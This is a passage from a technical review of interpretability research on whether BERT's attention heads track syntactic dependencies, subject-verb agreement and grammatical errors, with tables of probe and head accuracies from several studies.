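| Noun and noun | *cabinet keys* | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | *keys … are* | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Verb and particle | *pick up* | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

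Head 6-7 has the highest accuracy, but particles nearly always come right after their verbs, so a baseline rule that uses no grammar reaches 91.4%. For pairs of nouns, the best head does no better than the baseline. But for determiners, direct objects and objects of prepositions, the best heads beat it by more than 40 points.

For subjects, head 8-2 scores 58.5%, only 13 points above the baseline. Because 45.5% of subjects stand directly before their verb, a head could get most of that score from these easy cases alone. The score therefore doesn't show how often head 8-2 links the subject to its verb in sentences like the example, where three words separate *keys* from *are*.

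No head is a good parser overall. The best one finds 34.5% of all governors, compared with 26.3% for the rule of always choosing the next word to the right. In the example sentence, that rule would find the governors of three of the eight dependent words, and all three are determiners.

A head can also follow a regular pattern that differs from the treebank's. In possessives, head 7-6 picks out the *'s*, while the treebank marks the noun before it. Clark and colleagues counted the *'s* as correct.

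### Combining the heads

Since different heads follow different relations, the 144 maps together may contain more syntax than any one of them. To measure this, Clark and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the attention weights of a frozen BERT as input. It estimates the probability that word *i* is the governor of word *j*:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \left(w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\right)\right)$$

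Here *k* runs over the heads, and the probe learns two numbers for each head, *w* and *u*, one for each direction of attention. These 288 numbers determine how much the probe relies on each head, and they are the same for all words.

A second version also takes GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context, and uses them to weight each head according to the pair of words. For *the* and *cabinet*, for example, it can give most of the weight to head 8-11.

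| Input to the classifier | Governors found |
|---|---|
| None (always the next word to the right) | 26% |
| Attention from a BERT with random weights, plus word vectors | 30% |
| Word vectors and the distance between the words | 58% |
| BERT's attention alone | 61% |
| BERT's attention plus word vectors | 77% |

The random model kept BERT's pre-trained word and position vectors, but its other weights were random. The probe scored only 30% with this model, so its 77% with BERT can't have come just from learning grammar from its training examples.

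The more demanding control is a simple classifier given only the two words and the distance between them. It scores 58%, so attention adds 19 points, which is still a large gain. But the probe learned from labelled sentences how to combine the heads, and BERT's later layers may combine them quite differently.

### Whole trees, and the effect of training on CoLA

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) tested whether any single head contains the structure of a whole sentence. They used BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and 1,000 English sentences from the Parallel Universal Dependencies treebank.

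Taking the largest weight in each row doesn't guarantee a single connected structure. *Keys* might point to *are* and *are* back to *keys*, with both cut off from the rest of the sentence. Htut and colleagues therefore also computed the maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the highest total weight that connects all the words without forming a loop. They counted a link as correct whichever way it pointed.

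Most of the trees were only slightly better than linking each word to the next, even though the procedure that built them started from the correct top word of the sentence and the baseline did not. Htut and colleagues conclude that BERT has specialist heads for particular relations but no generalist head that parses whole sentences.

When they used the largest weight in each row, their results for single relations resembled those of Clark and colleagues. They also repeated the test after fine-tuning BERT on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

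| Relation | BERT-large | After fine-tuning on CoLA | Fixed-offset baseline | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3% | 96.2% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Object | 86.4% | 84.2% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Adjective | 84.0% | 86.4% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Subject | 60.7% | 59.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |

Fine-tuning on CoLA improves BERT-base's acceptability judgments from near chance to a respectable score, but in BERT-large it hardly changed how well the best heads follow syntax. The improvement probably doesn't come from heads getting better at following syntax. Attention may still have changed in ways the test would miss, because it selects the best head again for each model and relation and records only which word has the largest weight.

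### Agreement with a distracting noun

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, studied sentences built like the running example, in which a second noun stands between the subject and the verb. They generated 10,000 sentences of each of four types and measured how the verb's attention in BERT-base divided between the two nouns. For each layer, they averaged the weights over all twelve heads and computed what they call a confusion score:

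$$\text{confusion} = -\log_2 \frac{a_{\text{subject}}}{a_{\text{subject}} + a_{\text{distractor}}}$$

Here *a* is the average weight that the verb puts on each noun phrase. A score of 0 means the subject gets all the weight that goes to the two noun phrases, 1 means an even split, and anything higher means the distractor gets more. The table gives the mean score over all layers and the subject's corresponding share of the weight.

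| Example | Confusion score | Subject's share |
|---|---|---|
| *the cat near the dog does sleep* | 0.97 | 51% |
| *the cat near the dogs does sleep* | 0.93 | 52% |
| *the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep* | 0.85 | 55% |
| *the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep* | 0.81 | 57% |

All four scores are close to an even split, but they vary in the direction one would expect from the grammar. The distractor gets less weight when it differs in number from the subject, and even less when it is inside a relative clause such as *that can comfort the dog*. Psychologists have found that people also have less trouble with distractors in relative clauses. *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* is most like the second row, with singular and plural reversed.

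The average also hides a trend across the layers. In a regression by Lin and colleagues, the score starts at about 1.3 in the first layer and falls by 0.06 with each further layer. The distractor therefore gets more weight than the subject at first, perhaps because it is closer to the verb. By the last layer, the subject gets a little under two thirds of their combined weight.

Averaging over heads hides even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head gives the subject a weight of 0.90 and the distractor 0.02, while every other head in all twelve layers gives each noun 0.05. The score for that head's layer would be 0.48, but the mean score over the twelve layers would be 0.96. A nearly even average can therefore include a head that attends almost entirely to the subject.

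The two studies also measured attention in opposite directions. In Clark and colleagues' best subject head, the noun attends to the verb, so the link appears in the row for *keys*. Lin and colleagues measured the verb's row, so a head that sends the verb's number to the subject would hardly affect their score.

BERT's predictions suggest that it does somehow connect verbs with their subjects. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) hid the verb in each sentence and checked whether BERT scored the singular or the plural form higher. In Wikipedia sentences with one to four attractors, BERT-base chose the correct form 96% to 97% of the time. In artificial sentences with a prepositional phrase before the verb, it was right 85% of the time, the same as human participants in an earlier study.

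Word meaning may explain some of this success, since keys are more likely than a cabinet to be on a table. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) reports that attractors mislead BERT when sentences are grammatical but meaningless.

Lin and colleagues found clearer signs of syntax in BERT's vectors than in its attention. They trained a probe to find a sentence's main auxiliary verb, using only sentences where the main auxiliary was also the first, such as *the cat will sleep*. They then tested it on sentences where the first auxiliary is not the main one, such as *the cat that can meow will sleep*. The probe was almost always right when it used vectors from layers 4 to 11 of BERT-base.

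### Why agreement is harder to see than determiners

In *The keys to the cabinet is on the table*, every *the* comes directly before its noun, and no other noun is a plausible match. The verb is much farther from *keys*, so a head that favours nearby words on the right will do well on determiners but fail to link *keys* to *is*.

However, Clark and colleagues also found a head that links mentions of the same person or thing, even though these are often far apart. It linked a mention to a correct earlier one 65% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the nearest one.

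Choosing between *is* and *are* requires only information about whether the subject is plural, and that information can reach the verb through another word. One head could pass it from *keys* to the word *to*, and a head in a later layer could pass it from there to the verb. Neither head's attention map would show a large weight between *keys* and the verb.

Several heads could also connect subjects with verbs jointly, each contributing a modest weight. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) offers some support for this idea. It describes a much smaller model with a single attention head, which learned to connect subjects with verbs without any grammatical labels. BERT has 144 heads, so none of them needs to specialize as much.

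A map can also link a verb to its subject without showing whether the two agree. A head may put 0.6 of the verb's weight on *keys* whether the verb is *are* or *is*. The difference between the two sentences would then lie in the vectors, which the map doesn't contain. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes heads of roughly this kind in a left-to-right model. Some heads involved in agreement put a large weight on the subject. Others spread their weight over all the earlier words, and the spread changed only slightly when the subject went from singular to plural.

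Much of the processing of agreement may happen outside attention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the units most responsive to agreement in large language models are mainly in the feed-forward layers, whereas attention is more important for some other phenomena, such as the link between *herself* and the person it refers to. Attention still has to carry the subject's number to the verb, or the verb's to the subject, but the model could compare the two afterwards.

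The scoring method also causes a problem, because a subject's governor is not always the word that agrees with it. In *the cat does sleep*, *cat* agrees with *does*, but treebanks attach it to *sleep*. Universal Dependencies, the scheme that Htut and colleagues used, would attach *keys* in the running example to *table* instead of *are*. A head that connected *keys* with *are* would be counted as wrong, even though that connection is useful for agreement.

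Some of these links become visible when researchers combine many sentences. In *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, Jian and Reddy (2022) replaced words with others of the same category, as one might swap *keys* for *doors*, and derived a single structure from the attention weights across all the resulting sentences. On sentences with a long distance between subject and verb, the method recovered 79.5% of the target links, against 8.9% for an earlier method. The weights in any one map evidently depend a good deal on the particular words, which can obscure the grammatical pattern.

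Even a head that reliably follows subjects may not be essential. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced four such heads in GPT-2 to attend to a distracting noun, but the model's predictions still mostly matched the true subject.

### Evidence from other languages

A fixed-offset rule suits English because English word order is fairly rigid. Languages with other word orders provide a better test of whether heads follow grammar or merely position. However, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of syntax in Transformer models and found that 69% covered only English, and that 30% of all the results concerned BERT.

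*Does BERT agree?* (2019) tested several kinds of agreement in 26 languages, and BERT chose the right word in 94.3% of cases. It did best on determiners and on adjectives next to their nouns. It did worst on verbs and on adjectives that follow a verb, as in *the keys are small*, both of which tend to be further from the words they agree with.

Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) made the broadest comparison for attention in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*. They examined multilingual BERT, a version trained on 104 languages, using the same 1,000 sentences translated into 18 languages. Before building a spanning tree, they multiplied the two attention weights between each pair of words, one in each direction, so a link scored highly only if both weights were substantial.

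In every language, the best head beat the rule of linking neighbouring words, by between one point (French, Italian and Chinese) and 13 points (Czech and German). In English, the head scored 47% and the rule 36%. A one-point margin means little when researchers choose the best of 144 heads.

Averaged over the languages, the best heads recovered 88% of the links for determiners, 85% for adjectives, 64% for objects and 58% for subjects. Subjects were again harder than determiners, but they provided the strongest evidence that a head can follow grammar. In Hindi the verb usually comes last, so an object and its modifiers may separate it from the subject, and the best fixed offset finds only 10% of subjects. The head that Ravishankar and colleagues label layer 3, head 9 found 52% of subjects in Hindi and 60% in English, where the best fixed offset finds 39%. A head that relied only on position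 could not have found so many in both languages.

They then fine-tuned the model as a parser, and the score for the best English tree rose from 47% to 71%. They measured this on the training sentences, so memorization may account for part of the gain. Training a model to parse can evidently make its attention resemble syntax more closely. But the parser performed about equally well whichever parts of BERT they allowed to change, so good parsing didn't require attention maps that looked like trees.

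In *Logion*, Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023) applied Clark and colleagues' method to a BERT they had trained on premodern Greek, which has very free word order. Greek writers often marked a contrast with the particles *men* and *de*, roughly "on the one hand" and "on the other hand", which can be far apart. One head connected *men* with the particle that answers it 95% of the time, while always choosing the word at the best fixed distance was right 8% of the time. But the answering particle is usually *de*, so a head could succeed by looking for that word. Choosing the next *de* would be a better baseline. The gap for matching articles with their nouns is smaller, 86% against 54%, but harder to explain in this way.

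*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison, covering 29 languages and newer left-to-right models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Each model received a verb and a pronoun and had to produce the matching verb form. The study selected the 20 heads that most influenced the answer, then measured where those heads placed their attention weight as the model chose the verb's ending.

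In languages whose verbs change with the subject, an average of 29% of the attention weight went to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages whose verbs don't. Heads that mattered in two languages also divided their attention similarly in both.

Even in these influential heads, then, more than two thirds of the weight went to words other than the subject. The prompts were also easier than the running example because the pronoun came directly before the verb, as in *they are*, with no *cabinet* between them. A head that always attended to the preceding word could therefore have picked out the subject every time.

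## Heads that point to grammatical errors

A head that connects *keys* with its verb in a correct sentence may do the same when the verb is wrong, so researchers have to give BERT faulty sentences to find heads that respond to errors. Yin, Long and colleagues did this most directly in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020). In one test they trained a small attention layer on top of BERT, and in another they examined BERT's 144 heads. The first test gave much higher scores, but those scores measure the added layer rather than BERT's own heads.

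### Eight kinds of learner error

The error types come from NUCLE, a collection of student essays from the National University of Singapore in which mistakes are marked and corrected. Yin and colleagues chose eight frequent types and wrote a program that inserts such errors into clean text.

| Error type | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Article or determiner | Swaps, adds or drops *a*, *an* or *the* | *running out of the capital* |
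| Preposition | Swaps, adds or drops a preposition | *died for the plane crash* |
| Linking word | Swaps, adds or drops a word like *and* or *although* | *can read but write* |
| Noun number | Switches singular and plural | *The key to the cabinet are …* |
| Agreement | Adds or removes the verb's *-s* | *We needs a new form* |
| Verb form | Changes the verb's tense or form | *after they eating the food* |
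| Word choice | Substitutes a dictionary synonym | *Rooney's beginning meeting* |
| Word order | Swaps an adverb with a neighbouring word | *has been even argued* |

None of the eight is a spelling error. The program uses only correctly spelled words, so the results don't show how any head would treat a misspelling like *kesy*.

For each type of error, Yin and colleagues took 10,000 sentences of 10 to 60 tokens from a large collection of news text and put errors into half of them, usually one or two per sentence. They used 80% of the sentences for training and 10% for testing.

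A program that inserts errors automatically sometimes produces a grammatical sentence. For example, changing *cabinet* to *cabinets* in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* creates no error. Changing *keys* to *key* does, but the program records the error at the noun. A head that pointed to *are* would then count as wrong, although a reader could just as well blame the verb.

Errors of these kinds affect BERT's output. Yin and colleagues added them to the test data of four classification tasks, choosing the types in proportion to their frequency in the essays. They changed 13% to 15% of the words, compared with an error rate of about 6% in the essays. As a result, 2% to 7% of the fine-tuned model's correct answers became wrong. When a search program picked the most damaging errors, it overturned 25% to 34% of those answers while changing about one word in ten or fewer. It used word-choice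 errors most often, followed by agreement errors. However, replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning of a sentence, so some of the word-choice cases may not be mistakes by BERT.

### A probe trained only on whole sentences

In the first location test, Yin and colleagues froze BERT-base and trained a probe on the token vectors of one layer. The probe gives each token a single weight and adds up the weighted vectors:

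$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp\left(v^\top \tanh(W h_j)\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp\left(v^\top \tanh(W h_l)\right)}, \qquad s = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j h_j$$

Here *h* is a token's vector, and *W* and *v* are the probe's learned parameters. A simple classifier then uses *s* to predict whether the sentence is correct.

The training labels marked sentences as correct or incorrect but did not give the position of the error. After training, Yin and colleagues counted an error as located if the wrong word was one of the two tokens with the largest weights.

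They trained a separate probe for each of the twelve layers and for the input vectors, which contain no information from other tokens. The table gives the result for the input vectors and for whichever layer did best.

| Error type | Sentence judged correctly: input | Best layer | Error located: input | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 70.3% | 95.3% | 63.6% | 93.2% |
| Verb form | 67.4% | 91.4% | 66.7% | 96.3% |
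| Preposition | 62.5% | 92.5% | 24.1% | 71.7% |
| Noun number | 64.6% | 88.4% | 58.7% | 85.3% |
| Article | 60.8% | 88.3% | 39.1% | 55.2% |
| Word choice | 73.9% | 86.9% | 62.3% | 84.9% |
| Linking word | 69.5% | 85.5% | 56.4% | 83.9% |
| Word order | 48.2% | 73.8% | 17.5% | 67.8% |

On average, the probes classified 87.8% of sentences correctly and located 79.3% of errors when they used BERT's best layers, compared with 64.7% and 48.6% when they used the input vectors. (The 79.3% comes from the paper's text; the best location scores in its table average 79.8%.) BERT's layers evidently add a good deal of information about errors. On word order, probes using the input vectors did no better than always answering "correct", which would be right half the time.

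Articles are an odd case because the probe classifies 88.3% of the sentences correctly at the best layer, but no layer lets it locate the wrong article much more than half the time. Yin and colleagues suggest that errors that affect only nearby words give a weak signal. The probe may also find the signal on the following noun, since the noun's vector contains information about its article.

### The jump at layer 10

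For agreement errors, the location score rises from 59.6% at layer 9 to 92.4% at layer 10. Yin and colleagues conclude that BERT's higher layers locate errors involving verbs and distant words more accurately. The sentence scores make that doubtful. This table also includes RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT-base but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text.

| Layer | BERT: sentence judged correctly | BERT: error located | RoBERTa: sentence judged correctly | RoBERTa: error located |
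|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% | 54.4% | 88.4% | 93.5% |
| 2 | 84.4% | 60.0% | 90.9% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 89.2% | 64.2% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| 9 | 94.4% | 59.6% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 96.0% |

At layer 9 the probe already classifies 94.4% of the sentences correctly, so information about the mismatch must be present, but the probe doesn't rely mainly on the verb for it. By that layer, the vector for *keys* may contain as much information about the mismatch as the vector for *is*, and either would be enough to classify the sentence.

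RoBERTa's location score is 93.5%, 60.5% and 96.2% in three successive layers, while its sentence score rises steadily. Each probe probably learns to read the answer from one of several places where it is available, and which one may depend partly on chance in the probe's training. It seems less likely that information about the error's location disappears in one layer and returns in the next. The paper gives only one score per layer, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the probes were retrained.

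### BERT's own heads

Yin and colleagues then dropped the added layer and applied the same check to each of the 144 frozen heads. Some heads located 50% to 60% of the errors, and heads in the middle layers did best. The share varied by error type. Judging by the paper's plots, the best head for prepositions located around half of the preposition errors, while the best head for articles located only about a third of the article errors.

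This needed no training, so it looks like evidence that BERT's attention turns towards errors by itself. For comparison, picking two words at random from a 20-word sentence with one error would find it 10% of the time. With two errors, the chance of hitting at least one of them is

$$1 - \frac{18}{20}\cdot\frac{17}{19} \approx 0.19$$

Even allowing for the choice of the best of 144 heads, 50% to 60% is far above random guessing. But random guessing is too weak a standard, because errors of a given type don't fall on random words.

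A head could point to agreement errors without any information about whether a verb matches its subject, because these errors always fall on verbs. If it always put its two largest weights on verbs, it would point to every agreement error in sentences with two verbs, two thirds of them in sentences with three, and half in sentences with four.

When the probe is given only the input vectors, it cannot distinguish a wrong *is* from a right one, yet it still located 63.6% of agreement errors, presumably by favouring verbs. BERT's best heads therefore do no better on agreement than a probe with no access to the relation between subject and verb.

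The same objection applies to prepositions. The best heads beat the 24.1% that the probe achieved with input vectors, but a head that always favours prepositions could too.

Yin and colleagues report that head 2 in layer 9 and head 6 in layer 10 are good at pointing to both agreement and verb-form errors, and note that both types of error involve verbs. However, their plots appear to show these heads one layer lower, in layers 8 and 9. If the plots are right, the first is head 8-2, which Clark and colleagues found was best at connecting subjects with verbs. In that head, nouns put much of their attention on the verb, so the verb would get a lot of attention whether or not it agreed with its subject.

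### The missing comparison

Running the same heads on corrected sentences would test whether they respond to errors or just to verbs. If a head put a weight of 0.4 on *is* in *The keys to the cabinet is on the table* and 0.1 on *are* in the correct version, it would be responding to the error, or at least to the change of word. If it put 0.4 on the verb both times, it would be attending to the verb whether or not it was wrong. The paper reports no such comparison. Half of the 10,000 sentences were error-free, but they were not corrected versions of the others, and a score for locating errors is meaningless for sentences that have none.

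The paper also leaves out how it turned a head's table of weights into one score per token. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head produced this map for a four-token input:

| | [CLS] | *keys* | *cabinet* | *is* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] takes from | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| *keys* takes from | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
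| *cabinet* takes from | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| *is* takes from | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average of the column | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The column averages put *is* first and *keys* second, so the head would have located the error. In the [CLS] row, the top two words are *keys* and *cabinet*, so the head would have missed it. That row might seem the natural choice because the classifier bases its prediction on [CLS]. Many heads also put a large weight on [SEP], which would use up one of the two guesses unless the researchers excluded it.

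The instructions for the published code don't clear this up. *Source code for our ACL2020 paper* names a script for the trained probe and another for a masked-word test, but none for the test on BERT's heads. It describes a data format with columns for the sentence and whether it is correct, but no column for the position of the error.

### Which neighbours an error disturbs

Yin and colleagues did compare correct and faulty versions of the same sentence in the masked-word test, which measures BERT's predictions rather than its attention. They took sentence pairs from the student essays, including 2,513 pairs for agreement errors. The two sentences in each pair differed in a single word. The researchers hid the same word in both versions, up to six positions from the error, and recorded how much lower BERT's probability for that word was in the faulty version.

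Most of the effect was on the words next to the error. A wrong verb form lowered the probability of the preceding word by 0.14 on average, and an agreement error lowered it by 0.04. A wrong article mainly affected the following word, by 0.06.

The effect can be much stronger in individual cases, and it can extend beyond the next word. When *these group of people* replaced *this group of people*, the probability of *group* fell by 0.41. When *the nuclear reactor* replaced *a nuclear reactor*, the probability of *reactor* fell by 0.42 and that of *nuclear* by 0.31.

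Because the two versions differ only in the error, a general preference for verbs can't explain these results. The test gives better evidence than the head scores that BERT responds to errors in context. But it doesn't identify the heads responsible, and the averages by position are a poor guide to sentences like the running example. A subject usually comes right before its verb, so the drop at the preceding word may largely reflect subjects. In *The keys to the cabinet is on the table*, the preceding word is *cabinet*, and the drop for *keys*, four words back, would be hidden by averaging over thousands of sentences with an unrelated word in that position.

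### Agreement errors with a verb baseline

No later study appears to have repeated the test on BERT's frozen heads, but Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022) dealt with the verb problem in a test of BERT's vectors, in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*. They trained a probe on each layer to label every token as correct or incorrect, using 1,936 sentences by learners of English in which only the agreement errors were left uncorrected. They then tested the probes on pairs such as *The farmer near the parents smiles* and *The farmer near the parents smile*.

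Half of the test sentences were correct, so a probe that flagged every verb would raise many false alarms. Davis and colleagues calculated that this strategy would get an F1 score of 0.43 over the whole test set. On sentences with one verb, the strategy would find every error, but half of the verbs it flagged would be correct, for a score of 0.67. With two verbs per sentence, the score would drop to 0.40.

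Probes on BERT's first five layers only matched this baseline. Scores were clearly higher from layer 8 on and peaked at 0.89 in layer 12. So the later layers contain information about whether a verb agrees, beyond the fact that it is a verb. Davis and colleagues link this pattern to an earlier experiment, in which erasing grammatical number from the nouns' vectors harmed BERT's agreement only up to layer 8, perhaps because the information had reached the verb by then.

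The result depends on the training data. The best score fell to 0.73 when the probes were trained on the same number of sentences from corrected Wikipedia edits. Davis and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't encode agreement errors robustly. Probes on GPT-2 barely beat the baseline with either training set.

A successful probe also doesn't show that BERT uses the information. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared how well probes recover sentence structure from language models with how well the same models pick the grammatical sentence in minimal pairs, and found no convincing link.

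### Heads after fine-tuning on learner errors

The study closest to a replication at the level of individual heads is *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei, 2021), which fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether sentences from English exam essays contained an error. Bujel and colleagues scored each token by averaging the attention weights it received from all tokens, whereas Yin and colleagues don't state how they scored tokens. Bujel and colleagues also chose the best head on separate development data before testing it.

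Their method builds on *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (Rei and Søgaard, 2018), which added an attention layer to an older type of network to locate errors. Both studies used the same exam essays, so their results are roughly comparable. The ranking score in the table, mean average precision, is higher when the wrong words are nearer the top of a list ordered by attention weight. F1 requires a yes-or-no decision about each word.

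| Method | Ranking score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 34.0 | 23.2 |
| Counting which words occur in faulty sentences (Rei and Søgaard) | 37.8 | 24.6 |
| Best RoBERTa head (Bujel and colleagues) | 48.0 | 24.3 |
| Best attention layer added to RoBERTa (Bujel and colleagues) | 53.9 | 33.3 |
| Older network trained on marked errors (Rei and Søgaard) | 59.1 | 34.8 |

The best head is well above chance at ranking wrong words above correct ones, but using it to label individual words as right or wrong is barely better than random guessing and no better than using simple word counts. As in the BERT study, an added attention layer does better than the model's own heads.

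One reason for the low F1 score may be that a head must distribute its weights among the words even when a sentence has no errors. Bujel and colleagues give an example from the task of finding words that express uncertainty. In a sentence without any such words, the chosen head gave *shown* a score of 0.67. A large weight on a word therefore doesn't show that the head has found what it is supposed to find.

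The exam essays include spelling mistakes, and one example contains *the shutel buses we provide at this efect*. The best head gave *shutel* a score of 0.01 and *efect* 0.05, but it gave *provide*, which is correct, 0.29. This is only one sentence, but it suggests that heads that are good at finding errors in general may not pick out misspellings.

Nagata, Kimura and Hanawa (2022), in *Exploring the Capacity of a Large-scale Masked Language Model*, show that BERT as a whole can find a good share of spelling errors after fine-tuning on few sentences with marked errors. When they froze BERT and trained only a simple output layer, it performed poorly on errors overall. Yin and colleagues got much better results from frozen BERT, but their task was easier because each probe dealt with one type of error and only had to judge whole sentences, while Nagata and colleagues used a single output layer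 for every kind of learner error.

### Heads that help repair an error

Besides finding the wrong word, a head might also bring that word's vector closer to the right word's. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, looked for heads that do this, which they call robustness heads, in four types of translation model. They changed an article, a preposition or the number of a noun, then switched off one head at a time and measured the distance between the wrong word's vector and the vector of the correct word in the original sentence. If the distance was large without a certain head, that head had presumably been pulling the two vectors together.

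They then checked which words got the most weight in the wrong word's row of the attention map. For wrong articles in English, these were mainly nouns and adjectives. For nouns with the wrong number, they were mainly adjectives and determiners, and for wrong prepositions they were mainly verbs, nouns and determiners. These are sensible places to look for the information needed to correct the word.

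This method is a better way to choose heads than checking whether the largest weights fall on the error, because it compares the wrong word with the correct one. The attention results again lack that comparison. Issam and colleagues report what the wrong word attends to, but not what the correct word would have attended to. A head that connects every noun with its determiner would produce the same pattern in a sentence with no error.

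They also trained the models on faulty sentences, which made the translations less sensitive to errors. In the deeper layers, the wrong word's vector became almost identical to the correct one's, and the error became harder to detect with probes. If BERT does something similar, a fading error signal in its last layers could mean that the model has repaired the word rather than missed the mistake. BERT's sentence scores for most of the eight error types peak in layers 7 and 8 and then decline slightly, but nobody has tested whether repair is the reason.

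Fekete and Bjerva (2024) used Shapley values to find out which of BERT's attention heads matter for different grammatical phenomena in the BLiMP minimal pairs. A Shapley value estimates a head's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other heads. Heads that matter for related phenomena tended to cluster together. The method measures how much a head contributes to the choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, regardless of where its attention weights fall, so a head could rank highly without ever pointing to the incorrect word.

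## Judging acceptability from the shape of attention maps

A head may respond to an error without concentrating its attention on the wrong word, for example by spreading its weights more evenly over the whole sentence. To detect such changes, researchers have used topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with how things are connected, to summarise the shape of each attention map in a few numbers. A simple classifier using only these numbers judges the acceptability of sentences about as accurately as BERT does, so the maps contain a good deal of information about acceptability. It is less clear whether topology is needed to extract this information, or whether BERT's own classifications depend on it.

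### From an attention map to a graph

Researchers turn an attention map into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), by making each token a node and each attention weight an edge. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* to tell human writing from text generated by models such as GPT-2. On web text, a simple classifier using their graph features scored 86.9%, against 88.7% for a fully fine-tuned BERT.

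The softmax gives every pair of tokens some weight, so at first every node has an edge to every other node. The graph shows structure only after the researchers delete the edges with weights below a threshold. Since no single threshold is obviously right, they raise it in steps and record how the graph changes.

The four-token map from the previous section, with its invented weights, can serve as an example. In that map *keys* took 0.80 of its information from *is*, and *is* took 0.60 from *keys*. A common way to ignore direction is to keep the larger of the two weights for each pair:

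| Pair of tokens | Larger weight |
|---|---|
| *keys* and *is* | 0.80 |
| *cabinet* and *is* | 0.50 |
| [CLS] and *keys* | 0.30 |
| [CLS] and *cabinet* | 0.20 |
| *keys* and *cabinet* | 0.20 |
| [CLS] and *is* | 0.10 |

A connected component is a group of tokens linked by edges, directly or through other tokens. A token with no edges is a component by itself. A cycle is a path along the edges that returns to its starting point, and the number of independent cycles equals the number of edges minus tokens plus components. As the threshold rises, the example graph first loses its cycles and then splits into more components.

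| Threshold | Edges left | Components | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The three edges left at 0.25 form the maximum spanning tree, which Htut and colleagues used to look for grammatical relations. Here only the weights matter, and nobody checks whether the edges join the right words. The length of an edge is 1 minus its weight, so a strong link is short. The mean edge length in the tree is called H0M:

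$$H_0M = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{e \in T}(1 - w_e)$$

*T* is the tree, *w* is the weight of an edge and *n* is the number of tokens. In the example, the lengths are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so H0M is 0.47. A high H0M means flat attention. If the head had spread its weight evenly, every edge would have a weight of 0.25 and H0M would be 0.75.

Another group of features measures how far a map is from a fixed pattern, such as every token attending to the next token, to [SEP] or to punctuation. For graphs with unweighted edges, the distance is

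$$d = \sqrt{\frac{|E \,\triangle\, E'|}{|E| + |E'|}}$$

*E* and *E′* are the edges of the head's graph and of the pattern, this time with their directions, and the numerator counts the edges that occur in only one of them. At a threshold of 0.25, the example has five directed edges, including one from [CLS] to itself. The next-token pattern has three edges, two of which also occur in the example. Four edges therefore occur in only one graph, and the distance is √(4/8), or 0.71. The distance ranges from 0 for identical graphs to 1 for graphs with no common edge.

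Apart from these pattern distances, the features don't record which tokens the edges join. If *keys* and *cabinet* swapped places in the graph, the components, cycles and H0M would stay the same.

### Graph features on CoLA

In *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022) calculated these features for all 144 heads of BERT-base and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict CoLA's acceptability labels. One version used only H0M, a single number per head, and another used all the features. The table gives the MCC, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect predictions. "In domain" means development sentences from the same publications as the training set, and "out of domain" means sentences from other publications.

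| Classifier | Frozen, in domain | Frozen, out of domain | Fine-tuned, in domain | Fine-tuned, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's [CLS] vector | 0.037 | 0.082 | 0.580 | 0.536 |
| H0M of each head | 0.338 | 0.372 | 0.635 | 0.542 |
| All graph features | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.725 | 0.565 |

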